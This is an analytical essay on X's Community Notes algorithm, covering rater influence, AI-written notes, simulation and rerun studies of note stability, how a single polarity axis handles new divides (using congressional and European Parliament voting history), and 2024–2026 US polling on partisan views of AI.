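Weighting raters by predictability is questionable in a system with one axis. A rater who always follows their camp is easy to predict, while someone who judges notes by trust in institutions, or by another divide that the axis leaves out, is harder to predict and so gets less weight. If a new divide opened, the people who first rated according to it would lose influence just as their ratings became informative. The proof that the method gives the most precise scores assumes that raters are honest and that the one-axis formula is correct. Alimohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the method would change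 how people behave.

### AI accounts write notes but cannot rate them

AI note writers became active in September 2025. Indicator explains that X gives them an interface for finding eligible posts and submitting notes, but they cannot rate notes. They therefore change the set of notes being rated but not the rater pool.

The R Street Institute reports that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. These made up 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of those that reached helpful status. The accounts' monthly output rose from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February. Human writers produced about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month throughout, so the AI notes added to the total.

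AI writers flagged manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for human writers. The interface lets AI writers write only notes arguing that a post is misleading. Their notes could indirectly affect raters' positions, because the algorithm infers those positions from people's ratings of all notes, including those written by AI.

AI notes also compete for raters' time. Indicator warned that they could lengthen the queue of notes waiting for ratings, since a few accounts can write far more notes than volunteers can rate. R Street Institute found that AI notes needed 304 ratings for each one published, against 908 for human notes. By that measure, AI notes use raters' time about three times as efficiently, but a growing number of them could still draw attention away from human notes.

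## How much the consensus changes when the raters change

A change in the rater pool affects the public only if it changes which notes appear. Researchers have looked for this by deleting raters from X's data and rerunning its code, by simulating ratings of notes whose quality they set, and by following real notes after publication. These methods capture sudden or artificial changes better than gradual drift over years.

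### Removing the most active raters

Nudo and colleagues also ran X's scoring code on their full set of ratings. They then deleted every rating by the 10 most active raters, reran the code on the same notes and compared the notes' statuses between the two runs. They repeated this for the top 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 raters.

Letting old notes change required switching off status locking. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025), a note's status can change during its first two weeks and then stays fixed. X announced this rule in January 2023 and applied it to notes that were already more than two weeks old.

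With all raters included, 152,565 notes had Helpful status. Without the 10 most active raters, 4,587 of them (3.0%) lost it, and 7,768 other notes lost their Not Helpful status. Changes to Not Helpful status matter too, because X collapses those notes and contributors have to click to read them, which probably reduces further ratings.

For the larger removals, Nudo and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity, a measure of how far two lists overlap:

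similarity = notes on both lists / notes on at least one list

Suppose 100 notes have a given status in the full run. In a run without some of the raters, 80 of them keep it and 20 other notes gain it. The two lists share 80 of the 120 notes that appear on either one, so their similarity is 67%.

With 10,000 raters removed, the similarity between the original and new lists of Not Helpful notes fell to 69%, the largest change that Nudo and colleagues highlight. About 18% of the original notes had dropped off if the two lists were equally long, or 31% if no new notes had joined.

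The paper describes 10,000 raters as about 0.007% of the pool, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is about 0.8%. Its percentages appear to be fractions with a percent sign added. The removed raters also cast far more than 0.8% of the ratings, because they rate so often. *Two Fault Lines* found that the most active 1% of raters cast 23.1% of the ratings in the June 2026 data, or roughly 4,600 each. The largest removal therefore probably deleted about a fifth of all ratings.

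### How ten people can affect thousands of notes

The consensus score is roughly an average of adjusted ratings, and Goyal and colleagues point out that every rater has equal weight. Losing one rater therefore matters most when a note has few ratings and a score close to the 0.40 threshold.

Take a note with 15 ratings and a score of 0.41. One rater liked it much more than their position predicted, so their adjusted rating is 0.8. Without that person, the average of the other 14 is 0.38, and the note comes down. If the note had 300 ratings, the same departure would lower its score only from 0.410 to 0.409. (This ignores the penalties and holds all positions fixed.)

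A note can also lose its status even if its score doesn't fall. *Two Fault Lines* lists a minimum for net helpful ratings among X's publication rules, so a note that barely met it could fail after losing one supporter. Deleting raters also changes the fit for everyone else, which can affect notes that none of the ten deleted raters had rated. Nudo and colleagues do not separate these effects.

They conclude that the system is structurally unstable and that a few dozen very active people often decide which notes appear. But in the same results, 97% of published notes kept their status without the ten busiest raters. Some sensitivity is desirable, since an algorithm whose results stayed the same after losing a fifth of the ratings would be making little use of them.

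It's hard to say whether 3% is a lot, because the experiment has no comparison group. Nudo and colleagues did not remove ten ordinary raters, which would show how much the effect depends on the raters being very active. They also did not remove ten random raters with similar numbers of ratings, which would show whether these particular people matter beyond how much they rate. Their views could matter too, since the most active raters are more polarized than the rest. Running the code twice on identical data would show how many borderline notes change status for reasons unrelated to the raters.

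The experiment also assumes that other raters would not change their behavior. If the ten busiest raters really left, other people would see different notes published and might rate more, or differently. Raters do seem to have adapted when rating impact was introduced in 2022. Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after it, Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the correlation between ratings and how well rater and note positions matched fell from 0.79 to 0.53, though a change in the notes or the axis could again explain part of the fall.

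With the lock switched off, the result estimates how much the statuses depend on these raters. It does not forecast what X's users would see if the raters left now, because most of the 4,587 notes would be old enough to keep their status on the live platform.

### Simulations with known note quality

The reruns can show that a note's status changed but not whether the change was a mistake, because nobody knows the true quality of a real note. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by simulating notes with known helpfulness and positions, and raters with known leniency and positions.

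For each rating, the simulation added up the terms of the Community Notes formula. A sum of 0.6 produced a "helpful" rating about 95% of the time, and a sum of 0.4 produced a "not helpful" rating just as often. Truong and colleagues chose the settings to reproduce the real mix of ratings, which was 59.6% helpful, 37.4% not helpful and 3.0% somewhat helpful.

They then ran X's code on the simulated ratings and compared its decisions with the true values. A note counted as good if its true helpfulness was above 0.4 and its true position was within 0.5 of zero, the same limits X applies to its estimates.

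The algorithm did well when it had complete data. In a test where 2,000 raters all rated the same 2,000 notes, it published all but 1.3% of the good notes, and 7.0% of the notes it published were not good enough.

The main simulations were closer to the real platform, with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. That is an average of 92 ratings per note, but Truong and colleagues copied the uneven distribution of the real data, so many notes had far fewer. The algorithm left more than 40% of good notes unpublished across the conditions in the main comparison. (In a baseline with no polarization and no preference for rating one's own side, Truong and colleagues put the figure at 30–40%.)

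Missing ratings are probably a large part of the reason, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the true helpfulness of notes also varied twice as much in the main simulations as in the test with complete data.

Errors depended strongly on what the raters were like:

- When raters differed widely in leniency, more than 80% of good notes went unpublished. The formula used to generate ratings suggests why. With the general average at 0.17, a neutral note with a helpfulness of 0.45 gets a sum of 0.87 from a rater of average leniency (0.25) and 0.37 from a harsh one (−0.25). The first almost always marks it helpful and the second almost always marks it not helpful. The algorithm tries to correct for leniency, but it has only three labels and often few ratings with which to do so.
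- When raters mostly rated notes from their own side, the algorithm missed more good notes and published more poor ones. Both errors fell when raters mostly rated notes from the other side. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which approval from one camp alone couldn't determine how much of it was consensus.
- When the notes themselves were polarized, almost 80% of the published notes failed the standard. Polarized raters, by contrast, produced fewer poor notes among those published.

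Some of these errors are small. For example, a note with a true helpfulness of 0.41 and an estimate of 0.39 counts as wrongly suppressed. In a condition without polarization or preference for one's own side, the notes that the algorithm published were on average about 1% less helpful than the notes it should have published. The notes it left unpublished were about 53% more helpful than those it should have left unpublished, so it erred mainly by withholding good notes. Wojcik and colleagues were more willing to accept this kind of error when they designed the penalties.

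An organised minority can cause larger errors. Truong and colleagues found that a small share of raters could block good notes they targeted. Columbia Journalism Review reports at least twenty more appeals on Telegram like the one by Shadow of Ezra.

The simulations used more than 15,000 artificial datasets, but all of them placed raters on a single axis and divided them into two groups of equal size. The simulations therefore don't test the lopsided pools in the theorem about the neutral point, or a divide that the axis misses. Each dataset was also a single snapshot, so the simulations show that pools with different habits can give different results for notes of the same quality, but not what happens as one pool's habits change.

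### Notes that disappear after publication

On X, publishing a note changes who rates it, because many more contributors see it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, examined 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 43,782 reached Helpful status and appeared under a post, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost that status. The losses affected 11,901 posts, about 2,100 of which also had another note that stayed up.

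X introduced locking early in this period, so most of these notes must have disappeared within two weeks of their creation. Compared with notes on other posts, the odds of disappearing were 18% higher for notes on political posts, 17% higher for notes on health posts and 31% lower for notes on science posts. Notes also disappeared more often from posts by verified users, people with many followers and left-leaning authors.

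Chuai and colleagues counted ratings in 15-minute intervals for the four hours before and after a note first appeared. The number of ratings jumped by 39.3% on publication, with an increase of 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for notes that stayed up.

To find out who was responsible, they compared each rater's past ratings with those of the note's writer. They fitted a model with 200 axes, where X uses one, to record in detail who had agreed with whom. They then sorted raters into those who had tended to agree with the writer, those who had tended to disagree, and everyone else. The table shows the change in helpful ratings minus not-helpful ratings when a note appeared, per note and per 15 minutes.

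| Raters | Share of ratings | Notes that stayed up | Notes that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded with the writer | 26.5% | +0.087 | +0.298 |
| Everyone else | 65.6% | +0.070 | +0.287 |
| Opposed to the writer | 7.9% | −0.011 | −0.083 |

Notes that disappeared gained more support on publication than notes that stayed up. The opposed raters gave few ratings, and their extra rejections were far fewer than the new approvals from other people. A plain vote count would have made these notes look safer.

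A bridging algorithm's consensus score can fall even as raw approval rises. Suppose that all eight raters at +1 approve of a note, as do three of four raters at −1. If we ignore the penalties and the general average, the consensus score is the midpoint of the two sides' approval rates, (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875. After publication, 40 more raters at +1 approve, but only one of four new raters at −1 does. Raw approval rises from 92% to 93%, but approval at −1 falls to one half, so the consensus score falls to 0.75. The 40 new approvals don't raise the score because approval at +1 was already unanimous.

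Chuai and colleagues checked this explanation by rerunning X's algorithm without the opposed raters' ratings. Scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. They conclude that notes disappear more because of polarized or strategic rating than because of poor quality.

The rerun is good evidence that opposed raters lowered the scores, but not that they were wrong to. Removing a note's critics will usually raise its score, whether or not the critics were fair. A note may have had very few ratings from the other side before publication, in which case the later rejections gave the algorithm information it had lacked. The ratings give some support to the suspicion of bias, because opposed raters turned against notes that cited high-quality sources, and against notes that cited left-leaning or unbiased ones, but showed no clear shift against notes that cited right-leaning sources. Chuai and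 colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate personal bias, partisan disagreement and coordination.

### Repeated chances to cross the threshold

Some published notes would disappear even if everyone rated fairly. X recalculates scores many times, and each score includes some error because it depends on who has rated the note so far. A borderline note therefore has more chances to land on the wrong side of the threshold than it would in a single poll with a fixed sample.

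Suppose a note would score 0.38 if everybody rated it, and each calculation of its score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The note has a 16% chance of reaching 0.40, the score it needs to appear, in any one calculation, and an 82% chance of reaching it at least once in ten independent calculations. It would therefore probably appear at some point, even though it would fall short if everybody rated it. At the next calculation, it would have about a 69% chance of falling below 0.39 and losing its status.

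Conversely, a good note can disappear by chance. If its score would settle at 0.42, each calculation has a 7% chance of putting it below 0.39, so over ten independent calculations the note has about an even chance of disappearing at least once.

In practice, successive calculations have similar errors because they use mostly the same ratings. The chances are therefore lower than in this example, though higher than for a single calculation. The 30.2% that Chuai and colleagues found probably includes some of these notes, which appeared during a lucky run of early ratings and fell back as more people rated them. Chuai and colleagues did not estimate how many. The number of items that have ever passed the threshold would also be a misleading measure of a bridging algorithm, since it grows with the number of calculations.

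A note's status on X also affects who rates it. A note that passes the threshold attracts new raters because it passed, and they help decide whether it keeps that status. An equally good note that just misses the threshold doesn't attract them, so the two notes are judged by different groups of raters from then on. A poll avoids this problem because the pollster chooses the sample before anyone knows the result.

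The time of day or the week's news can also affect the consensus. Many notes get their status within hours, from the people online during one afternoon. Others get it days later, from whoever still sees the post. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes appeared on average 65.7 hours after the original post.

Locking a note's status limits how long this can go on, but only for that note. If the same false claim returns a year later, a new note correcting it has to pass with the raters and polarity axis of that time, and it may fail even if the old note is still displayed.

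## How a new divide enters a learned axis

When a false claim returns after a year, raters who once split by party over its subject may now split by age, or by whether they trust the industry involved. X learns its single axis from the ratings alone, so a new divide can enter only by changing the ratings enough to move the axis. Until the axis moves, the algorithm scores the new disputes very differently from the old ones.

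### Majority rule on a divide the axis misses

Suppose that a pool splits evenly between two parties and that the axis follows party. A new question then divides the pool 70% to 30%, in the same proportions within each party. An item that the 70% approve and the 30% reject has 70% approval on both sides of the axis. (This is an illustration with made-up numbers. It leaves out the penalties, the general average and the raters' leniency.)

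As in the earlier example of raters split by trust in institutions, the item gets a position of zero and a consensus score equal to its plain average, here 0.70. An item that only the 30% like gets a score of 0.30.

The result would differ if the axis represented the new divide. With the majority at +1 and the minority at −1, the pool mean is 0.4, and the item has a position of 0.5 and would score 0.50 at a neutral point of zero. The neutral point that the algorithm actually uses lies at the fraction *s* of the pool mean:

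| Fraction *s* | Neutral point | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 |

Missing a divide therefore has the same effect as representing it with *s* equal to 1, and it makes the score more sensitive to who joins. If newcomers change the split from 70–30 to 60–40, the score falls from 0.70 to 0.60 when the axis misses the divide, but only from 0.60 to 0.55 when the axis represents it and *s* is one half. X's limit on a note's position doesn't protect against a missed divide, because the note's position is then zero.

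On X, a majority needs to be larger than this example suggests, because the general average and the raters' leniency account for part of the approval. With the values Truong and colleagues used to imitate X (0.17 for the general average and 0.25 for typical leniency), a note on a missed divide would still be judged by headcount, but it would need about 82% approval to reach 0.40.

Real divides are rarely fully independent, so an axis may weakly reflect a divide that it mostly misses. *Two Fault Lines* compared one-axis and two-axis fits of the same Community Notes ratings. A note's distance from zero on the single axis depended mostly on its distance along the left–right axis of the two-axis model (standardised coefficient 0.53) and only slightly on its distance along the second axis (0.12).

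### When the axis changes direction

A one-axis fit follows whichever divide accounts for the most variation in the ratings, because this removes the most squared error. Whether a new divide takes over therefore depends on how much variation each item contributes.

An item that one party approves and the other rejects has an average of 0.5 in an evenly split pool. Every rating is 0.5 from the average, so the mean squared distance is 0.25. For an item on the 70–30 divide, 70% of the ratings are 0.3 from the average and 30% are 0.7 from it, which gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. An axis that matches an item's divide removes all of this error, and an axis independent of it removes none. The new divide therefore wins when

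0.21 × number of new-divide items > 0.25 × number of party items

That requires about 1.2 times as many items. Against 100 party items, 119 new ones are not quite enough and 120 are.

| Split on the new divide | New items needed per party item | Score of a majority-backed item before the axis turns |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 60–40 | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| 70–30 | 1.19 | 0.70 |
| 80–20 | 1.56 | 0.80 |
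| 90–10 | 2.78 | 0.90 |

The smaller the minority, the more heavily it loses and the harder it is for the axis to turn in its direction. X's filter would probably make this worse, because minority members would fail it more often. If it removed half of the 30% minority, the split would become about 82–18. The new divide would then need 1.7 times as many items as party, and the majority's items would score 0.82.

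The calculation assumes that everyone rates everything, that the two divides are independent and that there are no penalties. It also assumes that items on each divide favour each side equally often, because otherwise the leniency term would absorb part of the disagreement. Finally, it assumes that items are equally sharp, meaning that the gap between the two sides' average ratings is the same for both divides. Sharpness matters a great deal because variation grows with the square of that gap. If the gap is only 0.5 between the parties but a full point on the new divide, 30 new items are enough to outweigh 100 party items.

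When most cells in the rating table are empty, the number of ratings affects the learned axis more than the number of items does. A note with 1,000 ratings counts about ten times as much as one with 100, so a new divide could take over the axis sooner if it excites the busiest raters.

The axis also turns sooner if a platform fits only recent ratings. Suppose a platform has collected 100 party items a month for four years, and then starts to receive 200 items a month on the 70–30 divide as well. If it fits every rating since launch, as X does, the axis turns after almost six years. If it fits only the latest 12 months of ratings, the axis turns in the eighth month, even though people's opinions are the same in both cases.

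The divide that Community Notes' single axis misses is still some way from taking over that axis. Based on the errors *Two Fault Lines* reports for unseen ratings, the first axis removed 4.2 times as much squared error as the second in the July 2026 data and 6.3 times as much in the June data. Very roughly, ratings that split raters along the second divide would need four to six times their present weight for it to take over.

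If the divides are independent, the axis jumps from one to the other at the threshold. If they are correlated, it turns gradually. Suppose that 84% of one party and 56% of the other are in the majority on the new question, which makes the correlation between the divides about 0.3:

| Variation from the new divide, relative to party | Axis's correlation with party | Axis's correlation with the new divide |
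|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Half as much | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Equal | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Twice as much | 0.51 | 0.97 |

Halfway to the threshold, the axis still looks almost exactly like party, though it has already moved noticeably towards the new divide.

### Three outcomes

A new divide can stay below the threshold, line up with party, or become the main divide the axis measures. The outcome affects which disputes require agreement across camps.

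| Outcome | Party disputes | Disputes on the new divide | Example from the US Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new divide stays below the threshold | Agreement across camps | Majority decides | Civil rights, 1940s to 1960s |
| The new divide lines up with party | Agreement across camps | Agreement across camps | Civil rights after the 1970s |
| The new divide takes over | Majority decides | Agreement across camps | Slavery in the 1850s |

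A takeover could be hard to notice from the scores of old party items. In an evenly split pool, an item that one whole party approves and the other rejects scores 0.50 before the takeover, because the model corrects for party, and 0.50 afterwards, because that is the average rating. The scores before and after differ when turnout is uneven. An item with three supporters from one party and one opponent from the other would go from 0.50 to 0.75, and its position would drop to about zero, so a position limit would no longer block it.

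The examples come from legislatures because nobody has followed a rating platform for long enough to see all three outcomes. Legislators, like raters, judge a long series of items, and political scientists use models that learn axes from the votes and place each legislator on them. Gamba and colleagues describe the rating formula they analyse as closely related to these models.

In *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, Poole and Rosenthal (1990) fitted such a model to 70,234 recorded votes in the House and Senate from 1789 to 1985. The model predicts that each member votes for the closer of two outcomes, without using information about party. One axis accounted for about 80% of individual decisions, and a second added about three percentage points. Voteview, the website that now publishes the members' positions, describes the main axis in *About the project* as liberal against conservative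 for most of American history, and the second as reflecting differences within the parties over slavery, currency, nativism, civil rights and lifestyle issues.

### Civil rights below the threshold

Civil rights returned to the House's agenda in 1941–42. To see which axis explained these votes, Poole and Rosenthal used the proportional reduction in error, which is the share of mistakes a model avoids compared with guessing that every member votes with the majority. If 40 of 100 members vote with the minority, the guess is wrong 40 times, and a model that is wrong 10 times scores 0.75.

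For the next thirty years, adding the second axis always raised this measure by at least 0.10 on civil rights votes, and by more than 0.5 in five Houses. In several Houses, the first axis alone scored close to zero. Yet civil rights never made up a substantial share of House votes, so the main axis stayed where it was, as expected from the threshold condition.

The Senate passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 on a nearly pure North–South vote. A bridging algorithm with a single party axis would have scored the bill as a consensus because it had support from both parties. With a regional axis, the bill would have needed southern support to get the same score. Most people today would prefer the majority's verdict in that case. Majority rule on a divide that the axis misses is therefore not always the worse result, and the minority's ratings don't show whether it deserves protection.

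### Civil rights absorbed by party

By the 1970s and 1980s, the debate had moved from the status of Black southerners to measures that affected the whole country. More Black voters had registered in the South, and southern Democrats gradually came to represent minorities, as the national party did. Poole and Rosenthal found that the second axis then no longer contributed much, and that voting in Congress became nearly one-dimensional.

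Individual members of Congress had hardly shifted their positions since the Second World War, and most of the change came from new members replacing old ones. Southern Democrats who entered Congress before the key laws of the 1960s tended to be more conservative than those who entered after. A rater pool could similarly absorb a new divide through turnover alone.

Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, cite Carmines and Stimson (1989) on how civil rights came to fit the main axis, and Adams (1997) on abortion, which did so later. They suggest that such changes may come from the parties taking new positions, even if no one sees the issues as more connected than before. Party loyalty and a real change of belief would produce the same votes and the same ratings, so a bridging algorithm would treat them alike.

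Absorption is the mildest outcome for a bridging algorithm, because one axis can then represent both disagreements. It still changes who the algorithm treats as neutral. Someone who agrees with one party on taxes and with the other on the new issue moves towards the middle, where their approval of a partisan item has more weight.

### Slavery and the collapse of an axis

From the late 1830s to 1846, the second axis accounted well for House votes on slavery. Between 1847 and 1852, neither axis accounted for them well. The Whig party was collapsing, and Free Soil and States' Rights members were entering Congress in growing numbers. From 1853–54, when Congress passed the Kansas–Nebraska Act, slavery votes fitted the first axis exceptionally well. They made up a quarter of the House's votes in those two years, and Poole and Rosenthal think slavery most likely defined the axis.

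A quarter is much less than the 54% of items that a 70–30 divide would need in the earlier illustration. The old party divide had largely broken down by then, so the slavery votes probably had little to outweigh. A new divide can therefore take over because the old one weakens, even if the new one becomes no more common.

The record also suggests that one strong axis rarely replaces another directly. In the House of 1851–52, one axis classified 70.2% of votes correctly, and four axes classified only 78%. Poole and Rosenthal found a similar breakdown between 1815 and 1825, after the Federalist party collapsed. A bridging algorithm running through such a period would learn positions that explained little, so most of its scores would be close to plain averages.

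Events that look like upheavals often leave the axis unchanged. The electoral realignments of the 1890s and 1930s brought many new members into Congress, but those members took positions along the existing axis. On a rating platform, the equivalent would be a shift in the rater pool's mean position along an unchanged axis.

### Why strong parties make votes look one-dimensional

Poole and Rosenthal argued that voting in Congress has few dimensions. If members were spread evenly over two equally important dimensions and voted with the observed error rate, a single axis would classify about 69% of votes correctly. It actually classified about 80% correctly.

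Aldrich and colleagues showed why this argument fails when members cluster by party. They simulated legislatures of 101 members in two parties, with between one and 20 issues, and made the parties differ on up to four of them. In each of 3,600 runs, the members cast 525 votes, and the researchers fitted the usual model to them. Without a party gap, one axis fitted well only when there were few issues. When the party averages were about three standard deviations apart on the issues that divided them, one axis fitted about as well as it does in the real Senate, whether there were one, seven or 15 issues. The 1959–60 Senate, the least polarised since the Second World War, had a comparable gap.

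This is the takeover condition again. If opinions within each party have a variance of 1 and the party averages are 3 apart, the total variance on that issue is 1 + 1.5² = 3.25, compared with 1 on an issue where the party averages are the same. If the parties differ on several issues, a single axis captures all of those gaps but leaves out the disagreements within each party.

The researchers then fitted the model to each party separately, which removes the gap. In the simulations, this came close to recovering the true number of issues. In the Senate from 1945 to 2010, voting across the whole chamber looked increasingly one-dimensional, but voting within each party showed no such trend. The comparison between the simulations and the Senate is not a formal test, and the simulations assume that votes which split a party come up at random, whereas party leaders may keep them off the agenda.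 *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* supports the general point with evidence that voting which looks one-dimensional over a whole Congress was multidimensional on most major bills and policy areas.

A rater pool with two strong camps could mislead in the same way. A good one-axis fit shows that the camps disagree consistently, but there could still be many smaller divides within them.

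### The European Parliament

The European Parliament is a harder test because its members come from many countries and belong to national parties as well as European groups, so nationality or support for European integration could supply the main axis. In *Dimensions of Politics in the European Parliament*, Hix, Noury and Roland (2005) fitted Poole and Rosenthal's model to over 12,000 recorded votes between 1979 and 2001. The first axis predicted more than 80% of decisions, and a second added two to five percentage points.

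To find out what the axes meant, they compared the average position of each national party's members with outside data, such as left–right scores derived from the parties' manifestos. The main axis was left against right for all 22 years, and a member's country generally made no difference once party was taken into account. Attitudes to European integration, the issue that set the European Union apart from national politics, appeared on the second axis, mixed with a contest between parties in government and parties outside it.

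The meaning of the second axis changed in the meantime. Its link to integration was unclear in the first two parliaments and much clearer in the last three. The British Conservatives, who turned against integration, moved from near the top of this axis to near the bottom. If a platform named its axis only once, after an early comparison with outside data, the label could be wrong decades later.

Only about a third of the Parliament's votes are recorded by name. Political groups can ask for a recorded vote, so the sample may over-represent disputes on which they wanted to show unity.

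Legislatures probably absorb new divides faster than a rating platform would. European groups issue voting instructions and use whips to enforce them, which ties separate issues together. Community Notes raters get no such instructions, apart from occasional campaigns like the one on Telegram. A new divide might therefore stay independent of party for longer among raters, at least until politicians take sides on it.

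## Disagreement about AI and the divides that public input has found

Politicians in the United States have begun to take sides on AI. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported in October that Democrats were turning anxiety about AI into a campaign theme. Voters of the two parties still agree on many questions about AI, but they have moved apart on several since 2024.

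### Where the parties agree

Most Americans in both parties want rules for AI. In a 2025 survey, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slows AI development. Four in five adults said it should, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Only 9% wanted the government to put speed first. Because the question mentioned slower development, the answers show more than general approval of safety.

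The gap between the parties is smaller still on more specific rules. According to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 88% of Democratic voters and 83% of Republican voters wanted a guaranteed off switch. In both parties, 72% supported mandatory safety tests before release. The gap has to be small when nearly everyone agrees, but with 72% support overall, the parties could have differed widely.

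Most Americans also think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% hold this view, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

Local votes on data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, show a similar pattern. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local data center measures, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. They sided against the data centers almost every time. *Revolting Against Data Centers*, from the news site Capital B, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

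A result that lopsided would be hard to get if opposition came from one party alone. But these towns are not representative of the country, because measures reach the ballot where people already care about the issue. Opponents mostly cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, so someone could vote against a data center and still be enthusiastic about AI.

### Where the parties differ

The parties differ more on the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The share who thought AI was developing too fast was 64% overall, 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

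In the same poll, about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as a highly important government priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, with little difference between the parties. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with countries like China, while Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm.

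Competition with China also divides people who agree that AI is dangerous. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether the US should slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead.

Fox News (2026) found a similar pattern in May. Protecting the public interest was a priority for 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans. About six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans preferred that it act independently. Voters under 30 and those 65 and over differed by only five points on that question.

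The party gaps are therefore widest where a question about AI also raises an older dispute, such as the environment or cooperation with other countries. On a rating platform, some statements about AI would probably divide raters along the existing axis for the same reason.

### Party compared with age, sex, income and race

Comparing party with other divides is easier within a single survey that asks everyone the same questions. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults what impact AI would have over the next 20 years. The table gives the share who expected a negative impact.

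| Groups compared | Negative for society | Gap | Negative for them personally | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 43% and 37% | 6 | 33% and 29% | 4 |
| Women and men | 43% and 36% | 7 | 33% and 27% | 6 |
| Lower and upper income | 40% and 33% | 7 | 32% and 24% | 8 |
| Ages 18–29 and 65 or over | 48% and 35% | 13 | 37% and 28% | 9 |
| White and Asian adults | 43% and 24% | 19 | 33% and 20% | 13 |

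The party gap is the smallest in both columns, with independents counted in the party they lean towards. The gap between White and Asian adults is the largest, but it accounts for little of the national disagreement because Asian adults are a small part of the population. The figures for Asian adults cover English speakers only and have a margin of error of 5.6 points.

The age gap partly reflects uncertainty rather than opposing views. Similar shares of people 65 and over (15%) and under 30 (14%) expected AI to have a positive effect on society, but 21% of the older group were unsure, compared with 8% of the younger group.

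Other questions give different results for age. Pew found almost no difference by age, with between 61% and 65% of every age group thinking AI was advancing too quickly. Ortutay and Sanders report more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over, while another Fox News poll found that people 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say AI use was moving too fast. Women were consistently more worried than men. In the Pew survey, 68% of women and 58% of men said AI was advancing too quickly.

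Groups that use AI more do not necessarily view it more favorably. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group but have the gloomiest expectations of AI. Chatbot use differs far more by age than by party, with 66% of adults under 30 using chatbots compared with 23% of those 65 and over, and 50% of Democrats compared with 49% of Republicans.

*The Politics of AI*, a working paper that draws on Gallup's survey of the American workforce, finds that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans reported frequent AI use at work in early 2026. It also finds that the gap becomes statistically insignificant after controlling for education, and reverses after also controlling for occupation and industry. A party gap in AI use can therefore come from people's jobs rather than their opinions.

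### Evidence that the party gap is widening

Those comparisons mostly cover a single point in time, and the trend looks more partisan. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Democrats and Republicans have moved in opposite directions on two questions about trust. The table shows the share with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
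|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The reversal on government probably reflects the change of president more than views on AI. A Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2026, and people tend to trust a government run by their own side. The question about companies is better evidence because the companies are largely the same ones. On that question, the gap grew from one point to 12, but the overall figure was 59% in both years, so the national total alone doesn't show the change.

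Reputation surveys show a similar change. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, among others. For Anthropic, which had clashed with the Trump administration over its safeguards, the gap was one point. Some of the partisan gap therefore reflects views of particular companies and their relations with the president. Axios also notes that younger voters lean left, so their worries about entry-level jobs could explain part of the apparent party effect.

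Republicans and Democrats may have swapped places on general concern about AI. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's (2025) report on Pew's surveys. By 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) found the parties about level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. The parties could equally have been crossing over at that point, since Democrats were the more pessimistic party in every 2026 comparison above, though many people took the 2025 result as a sign that AI was a bipartisan worry.

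Combining different pollsters' results into a trend would be a mistake, though. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI around the start of June, and 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said it was too fast, a gap of five points. Less than four months later, the Associated Press poll found a gap of 22 points. Some of that difference could be real, but the two pollsters drew their samples differently and may have worded the question differently.

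There is also evidence against views on AI sorting quickly by party. In the September poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle it. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* describes doubts about government policy across age groups and education levels, with Republicans divided. Voters who don't trust their own party on a subject are less likely to copy its position.

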